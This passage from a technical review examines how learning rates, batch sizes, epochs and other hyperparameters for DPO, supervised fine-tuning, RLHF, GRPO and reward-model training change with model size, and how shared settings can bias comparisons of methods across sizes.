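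On SmolLM2-1.7B, the best value was 0.005, twenty times smaller. Copying it to the 7B model would probably have wiped out the method's benefit. On Zephyr-7B, the smallest value Viano and colleagues tried, 0.008, gave a win rate of 15.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 15.1% for the starting checkpoint and 23.4% at the best value. They also found that the best settings for the other methods could differ greatly between the 7B to 8B models and the smaller ones, so they retuned the baselines for the SmolLM2 family.

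They suggest that model size affects how much the loss should rely on the ratings, and note that their theory can't explain this because it leaves out optimization. The small and large models come from different families, so something other than size could also explain the result. A study that copied both methods' settings from 1.7B to 7B would handicap the rating-based method through β₁, which standard DPO doesn't have.

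## Supervised fine-tuning sweeps: learning rate, batch size and epochs

In SFT, the best learning rate depends much less on model size than it did in the DPO sweeps. O'Neill and colleagues trained nine models on four datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The best rate for LoRA stayed at 10⁻³ from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The best rate for full fine-tuning was near 3×10⁻⁵ and fell only slightly, if at all, as models grew.

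The three researchers work at Baseten, a company that hosts and fine-tunes models for businesses. Baseten benefits if one default setting works for every job, which is roughly what the paper concludes. The datasets come from its customers and are private, so outsiders can't repeat the sweep on them. The data are also unusually clean. A model drafts each answer, an evaluator built with the customer grades it and explains what is wrong, and the model revises until the answer passes. Noisier data could favor different settings.

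### The sweep

The sweep covered six Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 32B parameters, and three Llama models, with 1B, 3B and 8B. Each run trained for one epoch on 5,000 examples. The LoRA runs used rank 64 and combined four batch sizes, from 8 to 64, with five learning rates, from 3×10⁻⁵ to 3×10⁻³. The full fine-tuning runs combined batch sizes of 16 and 64 with four learning rates, from 3×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. Neighboring learning rates were about a factor of three apart. The plan included 1,008 runs in total.

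O'Neill and colleagues chose the best learning rates by validation loss, the average negative natural log-probability per token in held-out answers, measured in nats. They analyzed only the 970 runs that ended with a lower validation loss than the starting model.

They then fitted a formula to the best learning rate $\eta^*$:

$$\eta^* = C \cdot M \cdot \left(\frac{2000}{n}\right)^{p+q}$$

$n$ is the model's hidden width, and $C$ is the best learning rate for full fine-tuning at a width of 2,000. $M$ is LoRA's multiplier and equals 1 for full fine-tuning. The exponent $p$ sets how fast the best rate falls with width, and $q$ adjusts $p$ for LoRA only. A total exponent of 1 would give the $1/n$ rule from the width argument, and 0 would mean width has no effect. The fit minimizes the validation loss at the predicted rates, interpolating between the tested rates.

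LoRA's exponent was statistically indistinguishable from zero in both families. For full fine-tuning, $p$ was 0.27 for Qwen3, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.75. Qwen3's width grows fivefold between 0.6B and 32B, so an exponent of 0.27 lowers the best learning rate from about 4.6×10⁻⁵ to 3.0×10⁻⁵. The interval is consistent with anything from no change to a 3.3-fold fall, but excludes the fivefold fall predicted by the $1/n$ rule. For Llama, $p$ was 0.00, with an interval up to 0.97. Width only doubles between the 1B and 8B models, so these three sizes barely constrain the exponent.

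The flat LoRA result is not decisive, because the learning-rate grid may be too coarse to show a change with width. Maximal-Update Adaptation predicts that LoRA's best learning rate falls as $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the width. Over a fivefold increase in width, that is a factor of 2.2, which is less than one step of the grid.

The exact exponent hardly matters here, because using a learning rate of 10⁻³ for every LoRA run raised the validation loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning the rate for each run. For LoRA on this kind of data, a shared learning rate therefore gives a fair comparison across sizes, as long as it is close to 10⁻³.

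The dataset affected the best learning rate for full fine-tuning at least as much as model size did. The best rate was higher for datasets with more tokens per example. Between the shortest and longest examples, it rose by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.4 for LoRA and about 2 for full fine-tuning.

### Instability at the highest rate

At 3×10⁻³, the highest LoRA rate, results depended heavily on model size. Of the 144 runs planned at this rate, 38 failed to improve on the starting model, including all 16 runs of the 8B Llama model. Another 24 ended well above the lowest loss they had reached, and most of these used Qwen3 models from 4B up or the 3B Llama model.

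O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to lower optima in larger models, but that is hard to reconcile with their finding that LoRA's optimum doesn't move. More likely, the highest usable learning rate falls with model size while the best rate stays the same. If so, the response curve gets steeper above the best rate as models grow, whereas Lourie and colleagues found that the curve flattens in pretraining.

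A spurious reversal can occur even when the best learning rate is the same at every model size. If a study used a learning rate of 3×10⁻³ throughout, LoRA could look competitive at 1B and collapse at 8B, although 10⁻³ works well for both.

### Mixture-of-experts models

O'Neill and colleagues ran a full sweep on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks and so uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token. For LoRA, a learning rate of 10⁻³ was best in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size. For full fine-tuning, 3×10⁻⁵ was best in six of eight. The sweep shows that the rates carry over to a different architecture, but it doesn't show whether they carry over to a wider model, because this one is only as wide as Qwen3-1.7B.

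They also applied the defaults without a sweep to mixture-of-experts models with 80 and 235 billion parameters. The 80B model had a lower loss than the tuned 30B model on three of four datasets, and the 235B model had a lower loss than the 80B model on three of four. The default learning rate evidently works at these sizes, but they tried no other rates, so the results don't show how close it is to the best one.

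The first full fine-tuning runs at 80B used too high a learning rate, 10⁻⁴, which is 2.6 times the rate the formula predicts. After the researchers lowered it to 4×10⁻⁵, full fine-tuning and LoRA came within 0.003 nats of each other. A comparison using only the first runs would have mixed the effect of the wrong learning rate with the difference between the methods.

### LoRA, full fine-tuning and other settings

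When both methods were tuned, full fine-tuning had a validation loss at or below LoRA's in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. At the default rates, the gap narrowed from 0.008 nats at 0.6B to 0.003 at 32B. This narrowing may be a real effect of scale, but it is very small and does not reverse the ranking of the two methods.

Changing the optimizer moves the best learning rate much more than changing the model size does. O'Neill and colleagues compared AdamW with Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a unit instead of rescaling every weight separately. In full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, Muon's best rate was about a third of AdamW's, and its loss rose quickly above that rate while AdamW's stayed nearly flat. Muon would therefore have been well past its optimum at AdamW's best rate. With separate learning rates, Muon's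 loss was never higher than AdamW's on the four datasets, and was at most 0.012 nats lower.

Their test of LoRA's constant $\alpha$ shows how tuning settings one at a time can mislead. They tuned the learning rate with $\alpha = 32$, fixed the rate at 10⁻³ and tried $\alpha$ values of 16, 32 and 64. An $\alpha$ of 32 performed best every time. Since changing $\alpha$ is roughly the same as changing the learning rate, the earlier tuning had favored 32. Another $\alpha$ might do just as well with a learning rate tuned for it.

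### Is LoRA's best rate 10 or 33 times higher?

O'Neill and colleagues report that LoRA's best learning rate was a median of 33 times that of full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines had found a multiplier of 9.8 by fitting a formula of the same form to sweeps of 14 Llama and Qwen models. Those models cover several sizes, although O'Neill and colleagues describe the result as coming from a single scale. In their fit, Thinking Machines also found that LoRA's best rate depends on width in the same way as full fine-tuning's, so the ratio would stay near 10 at every size.

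Much of the disagreement could come from rounding to the grid. The figure of 33 is the ratio of two grid values, 10⁻³ and 3×10⁻⁵. If the true best rates were 6×10⁻⁴ and 5×10⁻⁵, a ratio of 12, the nearest tested values would still be 10⁻³ and 3×10⁻⁵. If the response curves are symmetric on the log scale, a measured ratio of 33 is compatible with any true ratio from about 10 to 100.

The learning rate schedule also differed. Thinking Machines kept the rate constant during each run, while O'Neill and colleagues lowered it along a cosine curve. When O'Neill and colleagues compared the two schedules for LoRA on Qwen3-8B, the constant rate was better by 0.0175 nats at 10⁻⁴, about equal at 3×10⁻⁴ and worse by 0.0448 nats at 10⁻³. A constant schedule therefore favors a lower LoRA rate. They did not run this test for full fine-tuning. Its best rate may shift by the same factor, which would leave the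 ratio between the two best rates unchanged.

Run length is another possible explanation. LoRA's matrix $B$ starts at zero, so changes to $A$ have little effect until $B$ has grown, and short runs need a higher learning rate to compensate. Thinking Machines has preliminary evidence for a ratio of about 15 in runs of up to roughly 100 steps. O'Neill and colleagues' runs took 78 steps at a batch size of 64 and about 313 at 16. But a small dataset doesn't always raise the ratio. With Qwen3-4B and 6,400 examples, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* also found a ratio of around 10.

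### A published rule for the learning rate

Thinking Machines has turned its results into a rule that users of its training service can apply without a sweep. Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters* gives a base rate of 5×10⁻⁵, a LoRA multiplier of 10 and an exponent of 0.0775 for Qwen models but 0.781 for Llama models. These are the LoRA rates that follow from it:

| Model | Width | Thinking Machines' rule | Best rate, O'Neill and colleagues |
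|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 5.3×10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 4.6×10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 4.9×10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 2.9×10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 1.7×10⁻⁴ | not tested |

The value for Llama 3.1 8B matches the default of about 2.86×10⁻⁴ in Thinking Machines' *Sweep case study*, so the software does use the steep Llama exponent.

Thinking Machines and O'Neill and colleagues both find that the best LoRA learning rate for Qwen barely depends on model size. For Llama, the Thinking Machines rule lowers the rate by 40% between 1B and 8B, while O'Neill and colleagues found no decline, and their rate at 8B is 3.5 times as high as the rule's. That gap is more than one step of their grid, so rounding alone can't easily explain it. Thinking Machines reports that its rule gives losses within 0.5% of those from exhaustive sweeps, and O'Neill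 and colleagues report that using their own default makes results only very slightly worse. Both can be right if the loss curves are flat near their optima, but then neither set of runs determines the exponent well.

The same software library contains a second rule that conflicts with the first. Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_full_finetune_lr_multiplier* scales the full fine-tuning rate in inverse proportion to the square root of the parameter count. From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B, this lowers the rate about sevenfold, while the width rule lowers it by 12%. In the same module, *get_lora_lr_multiplier*, which converts a LoRA rate from one model to another, includes the same scaling. A researcher who tunes a small model and uses this function for a large one could get a rate far below what either sweep supports.

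Thinking Machines' documentation has also changed its advice on the ratio of LoRA's learning rate to that of full fine-tuning. An earlier version of its *LoRA Primer* put LoRA's rate at "typically 20-100x larger, depending on model size", with a factor of 32 for Llama 3.2 1B and 128 for Llama 3.1 70B. The later version gives about 10 at every size. The old factors equal the model's width divided by $2\alpha$, with $\alpha = 32$. *LoRA Without Regret* derives this formula from theory and then rejects it because the measured ratio didn't grow with width, so the old factors probably came from the derivation rather than a sweep.

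If the best learning rate for LoRA is really 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, anyone who followed the old advice used a LoRA rate about three times too high at 1B and thirteen times too high at 70B. Full fine-tuning would then have appeared to gain on LoRA as models grew, purely because the conversion factor was wrong.

Learning rates for models outside the two families come from a few runs in Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 09*. The best LoRA rate was 4×10⁻⁴ for DeepSeek V3.1 and for a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters, and 10⁻³ for a Nemotron model with 120 billion. The tutorial tried only two or three rates per model, and the best rate for the 120B model was the highest one tried, which beat the next best by just 0.0009 nats. These results show no sign that the best rate falls steeply at large sizes, but they are too coarse to rule out a moderate fall.

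### Batch size

One epoch of 5,000 examples takes 625 updates at a batch size of 8 and 78 at a batch size of 64. O'Neill and colleagues found that smaller batches reached a lower loss because they allowed more updates. The time per epoch varied by only about 10%, since larger batches take longer per update. They therefore recommend no single batch size. The choice depends on how many updates a researcher is willing to run and how much memory is available.

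The best LoRA learning rate barely depended on batch size. For the smaller Qwen3 models it rose by about 17% per doubling, or a factor of 1.6 from 8 to 64 examples, and for Llama it didn't rise at all. The square-root rule for small batches would raise it by a factor of 2.8 over the same range. The shift was larger in the LoRA and PiSSA runs of Lee and colleagues, about fourfold for an eightfold increase in batch size. Researchers who change the batch size between model sizes, for example because the large model doesn't fit in memory, therefore can't assume that the old learning rate still suits both methods.

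Batch size can also change the gap between methods when each uses its own best learning rate. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that LoRA's loss increased more than full fine-tuning's as the batch grew, and raising LoRA's rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so a large shared batch size hurts both, but LoRA more. Neither group reports whether this effect changes with model size.

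For SFT, *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters* suggests a batch size of around 128 and at least 100 steps, and says that 1,000 or more usually work better. Thinking Machines adds that it isn't confident in its advice on batch size. With 5,000 examples, a batch size of 128 gives 39 steps per epoch, so reaching 100 steps would take three epochs.

### Epochs

O'Neill and colleagues trained the 8B models from both families for one, two, four and eight epochs on 5,000 examples, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Each epoch count was a separate run with a complete learning rate schedule. They measured validation loss, the score from the customer's evaluator, and accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions unrelated to the customer's task.

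The best number of epochs depends on which of these measures is used. Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose in every case, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The evaluator's score stayed level or rose through eight epochs. IFEval accuracy fell in about half the cases, most sharply on tasks with many instructions. With full fine-tuning on the support data, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Accuracy fell about as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

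Some of the damage comes from the high learning rate rather than the repetition. In a single test on the support data, eight epochs of training gave nearly the same validation loss with a constant learning rate (0.13) as with decay (0.14), but IFEval accuracy was 0.15 with the constant rate and 0.39 with decay. Two methods with the same epoch count could therefore cause different amounts of forgetting if their learning rate schedules differ.

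More data did not make more epochs useful. The researchers repeated the LoRA runs with 10,000 and 15,000 examples on three of the tasks, and four epochs gave a higher validation loss than the best shorter run in all 12 cases. When the total number of examples processed was the same, training on 10,000 distinct examples gave a loss 16% lower on average than repeating 5,000. IFEval accuracy was lower after four epochs than after one in ten of the 12 cases, by 0.15 on average.

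Qwen3-1.7B overfitted more than the 8B models, and its loss climbed faster after the minimum. This is evidence against the argument that larger models memorize sooner and so need fewer epochs, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Training both sizes for eight epochs would hurt the smaller model more on validation loss, while two epochs would be close to best for both.

Few epochs aren't best for all SFT data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied examples with long written-out reasoning and kept the number of updates fixed. Training for many epochs on a small dataset substantially outperformed training for fewer epochs on a larger one, across several models and benchmarks. The best dataset size depended on the model and the data.

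The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the case for two epochs is based on validation loss and forgetting, while the case for repetition is based on benchmark scores for the trained skill. Baseten's evaluator scores didn't fall with repetition either. A study that compares methods at a single epoch count should therefore check that the count suits each method on the benchmark used to rank them.

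### Why DPO's best rate falls and SFT's does not

Mahadik and colleagues found that the best DPO learning rate for chat falls tenfold from Qwen3-1.7B to 14B. Over the same range, the formula for full fine-tuning in SFT predicts that the best rate falls by a factor of about 1.3, or 2 at the upper end of the interval. If both estimates are right, reusing the 1.7B rates at 14B handicaps only DPO. With the curvature of 6 from the invented examples, DPO would lose 6 points and SFT less than 0.1.

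LoRA can't explain much of the difference. The DPO runs trained all the weights, so the fair comparison is with full fine-tuning, whose best SFT rate also changes little. The SFT grid is also fine enough to show a tenfold fall, which would cover two of its steps. Neither group tested DPO with LoRA, so it is unknown whether LoRA would flatten the DPO trend.

The difference in selection metric is a more plausible explanation. O'Neill and colleagues selected rates by validation loss and Mahadik and colleagues by benchmarks, and in DPO the static benchmarks showed no steady decline. But the disagreement remains when both methods use validation loss, because the DPO search that minimized it also chose a rate about eleven times lower at 14B than at 1.7B. The reverse check, choosing SFT rates by chat quality, is incomplete because O'Neill and colleagues compared validation loss with the customer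 evaluators' scores only at 8B, where lower loss went with higher scores (rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88). Those evaluators also determined which answers entered the training data, so their scores aren't an independent measure of chat quality.

The data and the length of the runs probably matter too. The best DPO learning rate fell with size on Dolci but not on UltraFeedback, where the runs were less than a quarter as long and their step counts were within the range of the Baseten sweep (78 to 625). Perhaps the best rate falls with size only when a run is long enough for large models to drift too far. The SFT stage of the DPO study casts some doubt on this, because it lasted about 30,000 steps and still no learning rate was consistently best across sizes. But that sweep was coarse, so it could have missed a gradual trend.

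The remaining possible explanation is the objective. SFT trains a model toward fixed answers, and moving further toward them usually helps until the model overfits. DPO only requires the preferred answer to become more likely relative to the rejected one, so a model can keep lowering the loss while its own answers get worse. If larger models change their outputs more per step, their answers would start to get worse at a lower learning rate. This explanation fits the sweeps but is untested, because the two sets of runs also differ in data, length, starting checkpoint and selection metric. A direct test would train the same Qwen3 checkpoints with DPO on the Dolci pairs and with SFT on the preferred answers alone, for the same number of steps, and choose both learning rates on the same benchmarks.

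## Reinforcement learning and reward models: what studies across sizes held fixed

Studies of reinforcement learning and reward models compare models that differ in size by a factor of up to 4,000, a much wider range than in the DPO and SFT sweeps, but they seldom tune the learning rate at each size. Their conclusions may still be right, but a fixed setting that suits some sizes poorly could also explain the results. How likely that is depends on the setting and on how large the reported effect is.

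*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., Anthropic, 2022) trained chat assistants with PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) compared DPO with two related losses. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng et al., 2025) measured how efficiently models learn mathematics with GRPO. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin et al., 2025) trained reward models on votes from an internet forum.

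| Study | Sizes | What changed with size | Held constant | Swept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 13M–52B | PPO hurt small models on benchmarks and helped large ones | KL coefficient 0.001; learning rate at 1% of each model's pretraining rate | several settings, sizes not stated |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 1B–6.9B | the smallest model drifted furthest and got worse soonest | learning rate 5×10⁻⁷, batch size 128, one epoch | β, at every size |
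| Tan and colleagues | 0.5B–72B | larger models learned more efficiently, with smaller gains beyond 32B | learning rate 10⁻⁶, batch size 512, KL coefficient 0.001 | group size, at 7B |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5B–72B | only the largest model improved on every test with objective answers | learning rate 3×10⁻⁶, batch size 10,000 | learning rate and batch size, at 7B |

### The alignment tax on small models

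Bai and colleagues trained seven models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using PPO and a reward model trained on crowdworkers' choices, and tested them on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense. Without worked examples in the prompt, the small models scored lower on average than plain language models of the same size, which the researchers called an "alignment tax". The 13B and 52B models scored higher, an "alignment bonus". With worked examples, RLHF made little difference to the two largest models. On a test of Python programming, RLHF also lowered the small models' scores and raised the large models' scores. The researchers warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

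The RLHF learning rate was 1% of each model's pretraining rate, so it differed across sizes. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the pretraining, but its appendix on it lists layer widths and no learning rates, so the RLHF rates can't be worked out from it. Developers usually pretrain larger models at lower rates, so the RLHF rate probably fell with size too. Scaling the rate this way is better than using one rate for all seven models, but width grew sixteenfold, from 512 to 8,192, and nothing shows that 1% was about right for both the smallest and largest models. Bai and colleagues report "a variety of hyperparameter scans" without saying which model sizes they used.

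The shared KL coefficient is a less likely cause. The divergence from the starting model typically stayed below 100, so a coefficient of 0.001 subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. A reward difference of 0.1 equals about 17 Elo points by the paper's conversion. The researchers thought the penalty might be completely unnecessary. But such a weak penalty would have done little to counteract a learning rate too high for the small models.

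Training instability is a better reason to suspect the settings. Bai and colleagues found that more PPO passes over each batch of answers typically made training more stable. They used one pass for the runs across sizes, two for a set of robustness experiments and four for their final models. Smaller models were generally harder to stabilize, and they left a 3B programming model out of the results because they couldn't train it stably. The comparison across sizes therefore used the least stable of the three settings, even for the small models that were hardest to stabilize. More passes might have reduced the tax, but the paper reports no runs that test this.

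Other differences between the sizes would remain even with perfect tuning. Almost all the preference data came from conversations with 52B models, so the reward model was trained on few answers like those of a small model. The small models also began RLHF from checkpoints trained to imitate a prompted 52B model, so comparing them with plain language models measures the combined effect of imitation training and RLHF. The multiple-choice prompts listed the possible answers, which tends to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones.

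RLHF did work on small models by its own standard, since crowdworkers preferred the trained versions even for models more than fifty times smaller than the largest. There is good evidence that the small models in these runs got worse at other tasks after RLHF, but it is much less certain that this is unavoidable for small models.

### Drift and over-optimization at a shared β

Rafailov and colleagues studied over-optimization, in which a model keeps drifting from its reference while the quality of its answers peaks and then falls. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 judged the summaries. Besides DPO, they tested IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). All three losses depend on the same quantity $z = \beta m$, where $m$ is the margin from the DPO loss:

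$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(z) \qquad \text{IPO: } (z-1)^2 \qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\,1-z)$$

The study tested seven values of β for each loss at each model size. At the same β, the 1B model ended with a much higher KL divergence from its reference model and lower win rates than the larger models did. Its answers got worse almost as soon as it began to move away from the reference. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimization, and with IPO it showed little or none.

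This is direct evidence that the same β doesn't constrain models of different sizes equally. The weaker model moved further, as in the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, although the width argument predicts more drift in wider models. In these runs, the small model's weakness apparently mattered more than its width.

The comparison across sizes is fairer than most because the researchers swept β separately at each size. They also evaluated four intermediate checkpoints of each run, which is a rough sweep of training length, and plotted win rate against the square root of the KL divergence, so readers can compare models that have drifted equally far. They didn't vary the learning rate. Because the learning rate and β both affect drift, the β sweep can partly compensate for a badly chosen learning rate, but probably not fully.

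The timing of the peak suggests that other learning rates should be tested. In many of the runs with a weak constraint, the best checkpoint came a quarter of the way through the epoch, at about step 180 of 719 with a batch size of 128. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 150 steps, so these models had trained at the full rate for only about 30 steps before their results began to fall. A lower rate might have raised the peak, perhaps by a different amount at each model size.

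In the DPO sweeps on Qwen3, however, the small models (0.6B and 1.7B) did best at learning rates of 4×10⁻⁶ to 8×10⁻⁶, around ten times the rate at which Pythia 1B already drifted too far. These results don't contradict each other, because the model families, data, benchmarks and optimizers all differ, but they make it risky to infer a rule about small models from either one.

The same β also has a different effect in each of the three losses. The IPO loss is lowest at $m = 1/\beta$ and pulls larger margins back toward that value. DPO still pushes the margin up at that point, with 54% of its initial weight. The lower drift that Rafailov and colleagues observed for IPO at a given β is therefore partly a result of the formula. Ranking the losses at one shared β would favor whichever loss that value suited, while comparing them at equal KL avoids this particular problem.

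In PPO runs, Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of drift, during much of training. When policies of different sizes trained against the same 52B reward model, their lines were roughly parallel, so equal drift produced equal gains in reward. However, those scores came from the reward model, which becomes less reliable as policies optimize against it. Measured by win rates from GPT-4, which was not part of the training process, equal drift hurt the small Pythia model more.

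Neither the training loss nor accuracy on preference pairs would have been a good guide for tuning these runs. For DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no relationship with win rate. For IPO, the two rose together slightly, but only because larger models did better on both, and the relationship disappeared within each size. A researcher who pooled the sizes could wrongly conclude that accuracy is a reasonable way to choose β at a given size.

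### GRPO from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Tan and colleagues trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. They repeated each configuration three times and measured test loss $L$, the share of 500 held-out problems that a model gets wrong. For a model with $N$ parameters and a training compute of $C$, they fitted

$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

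The slope $k(N)$ is the learning efficiency, and $E(N)$ sets the level of the line. One fit for the base models gives $K_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0 = 13.1$ billion. With these values, ten times as much compute reduces errors by 1% at 0.5B, 10% at 7B, 20% at 32B and 23% at 72B. Efficiency rises with model size, but the gains get smaller.

All of these runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the value that *DeepSeekMath* chose for a 7B model and that Li also used. Qwen2.5's width grows about ninefold from 0.5B to 72B. If the best rate for GRPO falls with width, 10⁻⁶ may be too low for the smallest models and too high for the largest. The small models would then appear to learn more slowly than they can, and the largest would underperform, which would exaggerate the leveling-off. Both errors would bend the curve toward the formula's shape. None of these runs shows whether the best rate for GRPO does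 fall with width, so these errors are only a possibility.

Repeating runs doesn't remove the error from a badly suited learning rate, and the other usual signs of a reliable result don't help much either. Tan and colleagues also predicted the 72B model's results from fits to smaller models, and their fits explained more than 99% of the variance. But if the performance loss from a shared learning rate changes smoothly with size, the fitted $k(N)$ will include that loss. They then found the same functional form in Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B using identical GRPO settings, so any bias from the learning rate could have carried over.

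The definition of efficiency also favors large models. A model that improves from 2% to 7% correct has more than tripled its successes but reduced its errors by only 5%, while one that improves from 50% to 60% has reduced its errors by 20%. Much of the gap in $k$ between small and large models may therefore reflect their starting accuracy, which no choice of learning rate would change. The finding that larger models end with higher scores looks safe, since the final pass rate of the base models rose from 7% at 0.5B to 61% at 72B, but the exact point where efficiency levels off is a much weaker result.

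The ranking of the 32B and 72B models also reverses during training. For the same amount of compute, the 32B model is ahead at first and behind later. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the number of training steps, since a smaller model can take more steps with the same compute. That could cause a reversal even if the learning rate were well tuned for both models. But a learning rate chosen for the 72B model could help that model improve more per step, and so shift the crossing point or move it outside the tested range.

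Group size is the only setting that Tan and colleagues report sweeping. On the 7B models, they tried groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers per question. Groups of 32 gave the lowest loss for a given number of questions. When they compared groups at equal compute, the best group size grew with the compute budget, and they recommend choosing it accordingly.

The best group size probably depends on the model too, because a model learns only from groups that mix right and wrong answers. If a model solves every question with the same probability, 44% of groups of eight and 90% of groups of 32 are mixed at the 0.5B model's final pass rate of 7%. At the 72B model's rate of 61%, 98% of groups of eight are mixed. Larger groups would thus help the small model much more, at least per question, a difference the 7B sweep can't detect.

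The training data also depend on one model size. Tan and colleagues ordered the problems from easy to hard by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved them. Problems that are easy for a 7B model may be nearly impossible for a 0.5B model, which would then spend its early steps on groups with no correct answers.

Repeating data seems to matter less. With total training fixed, using each problem up to 25 times gave about the same final loss as using more distinct problems, and clear overfitting appeared only at 100 repetitions. In the Baseten sweep of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, validation loss rose after about two epochs. In GRPO the model writes new answers on each pass, so repeating a problem doesn't give it the same text to memorize. Using the same number of passes for every model size is therefore probably safer in reinforcement learning than in SFT.

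Tests outside mathematics complicate the idea of an alignment tax on small models. Programming and science scores barely moved at any size, while on logic puzzles larger models got worse, particularly those with 14 billion parameters. The 2022 result came from different rewards, data and base models, so these tests don't refute it, but they show that damage from reinforcement learning isn't always concentrated in the smallest models. A shared learning rate of 10⁻⁶ could also cause this pattern if it is too high for large models.

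### Reward models at one learning rate

Reward models have their own hyperparameters, so a reinforcement learning study that trains a separate reward model for each size can introduce a tuning problem before policy training starts. Askell and colleagues may have had this problem when they trained preference models, another name for reward models, on forum votes and Wikipedia edits, using 10% of each model's pretraining learning rate. The 52B model's loss departed from the trend of the smaller models, which they said could be due to too little data, a limit set by randomness in the data, or poorly chosen hyperparameters. They couldn't distinguish between these explanations from their scaling runs.

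Wang and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, scaled up this idea by training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters to predict which of two Stack Exchange answers had more votes. Each model trained on about 15 million pairs once, in batches of 10,000. With more data, all three sizes steadily improved at spotting deliberately flawed answers. On six tests with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, the 1.5B model didn't improve on any, the 7B model improved weakly on two, and the 72B model improved on all six. The paper calls this emergence, meaning an ability that appears only in larger models.

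A poor learning rate probably doesn't explain the whole difference. At 7B, rates of 10⁻⁶, 3×10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ gave similar results, with 3×10⁻⁶ slightly ahead. The 7B model is about 2.3 times as wide as the 1.5B model, and the 72B model is about 2.3 times as wide as the 7B model. If the best rate is inversely proportional to width, it should be about 2.3 times higher at 1.5B than at 7B, and about 2.3 times lower at 72B. Both shifts are smaller than the roughly threefold changes that made little difference at 7B. The 1.5B model also learned to spot flawed answers at the shared rate, so its training didn't fail outright.

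This argument assumes that the response curve is about as flat at the other two sizes. That may not hold, because in the SFT sweeps larger models became unstable at a LoRA learning rate that was stable for smaller ones. The 72B reward model's gradients spiked after about 12.6 million pairs, along with a sudden drop in training loss. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of a better representation of preferences, but a gradient spike can also be a symptom of a learning rate close to the limit of stability. A 72B run at 10⁻⁶ would help distinguish between these explanations.

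The batch-size sweep is less informative than the learning-rate sweep. Performance improved up to a batch size of 40,000, but every run had 256 steps, so the runs with the largest batches trained on sixteen times as much data as those with the smallest. The sweep therefore doesn't show which batch size works best when the dataset is fixed, as it was across model sizes.

The choice of measure could matter more than either setting. The main results use test loss, which penalizes a model heavily for being confident and wrong. If a reward model's scores spread further apart during training, its loss can rise even while it ranks the same number of pairs correctly. Some of the 7B model's rising losses on hard tests might reflect overconfidence, which a shorter run or a lower learning rate could reduce. Reporting accuracy alongside loss at each size would show how much of the emergence is a change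 in ranking ability.

The best training length depended on the benchmark, even for one model. Wang and colleagues used the 72B reward model to pick the best of 256 answers by another model. The picks scored highest on AlpacaEval after the reward model had trained on 0.6 million pairs, but on Arena-Hard they kept improving up to 10 million. AlpacaEval's judge tends to score long answers higher, and the reward model's bias toward length weakened during training. On tests of subjective preference, the 72B model showed no clear advantage over the 7B model until the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, after which it did better on two of the three sets of human or AI judgments.

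## Method rankings after every method is tuned

Most of the gaps between methods shrink to a point or two once researchers tune each method separately, though at least one gap persists and grows with model size. The evidence comes from re-evaluations of LoRA and the preference losses related to DPO, both of which have many published variants. These studies searched for each method's best settings before ranking it, which the reinforcement learning comparisons across model sizes mostly did not do.

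### LoRA and nine variants

Papers on LoRA variants report large gains. DoRA, which learns the length and direction of each weight vector separately, had a reported improvement of 37.2% over LoRA on commonsense reasoning, and LoFT had a reported further improvement of 40% over DoRA. To see how such results came about, Lee and colleagues audited 64 papers. They found that many used a single learning rate, and that some researchers had tuned their own method but left LoRA at inherited settings. Only one paper varied learning rate, batch size and rank.

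Lee and colleagues then trained models with LoRA and nine of its variants, using the same data and code. Five variants, including PiSSA, change how the added matrices are initialized. Three change their structure, and one changes the optimizer. In the fullest comparison, they trained Qwen3-0.6B on 100,000 mathematics examples at rank 128 and a batch size of 64, with learning rates from 2×10⁻⁶ to 2×10⁻³ and three runs per setting.

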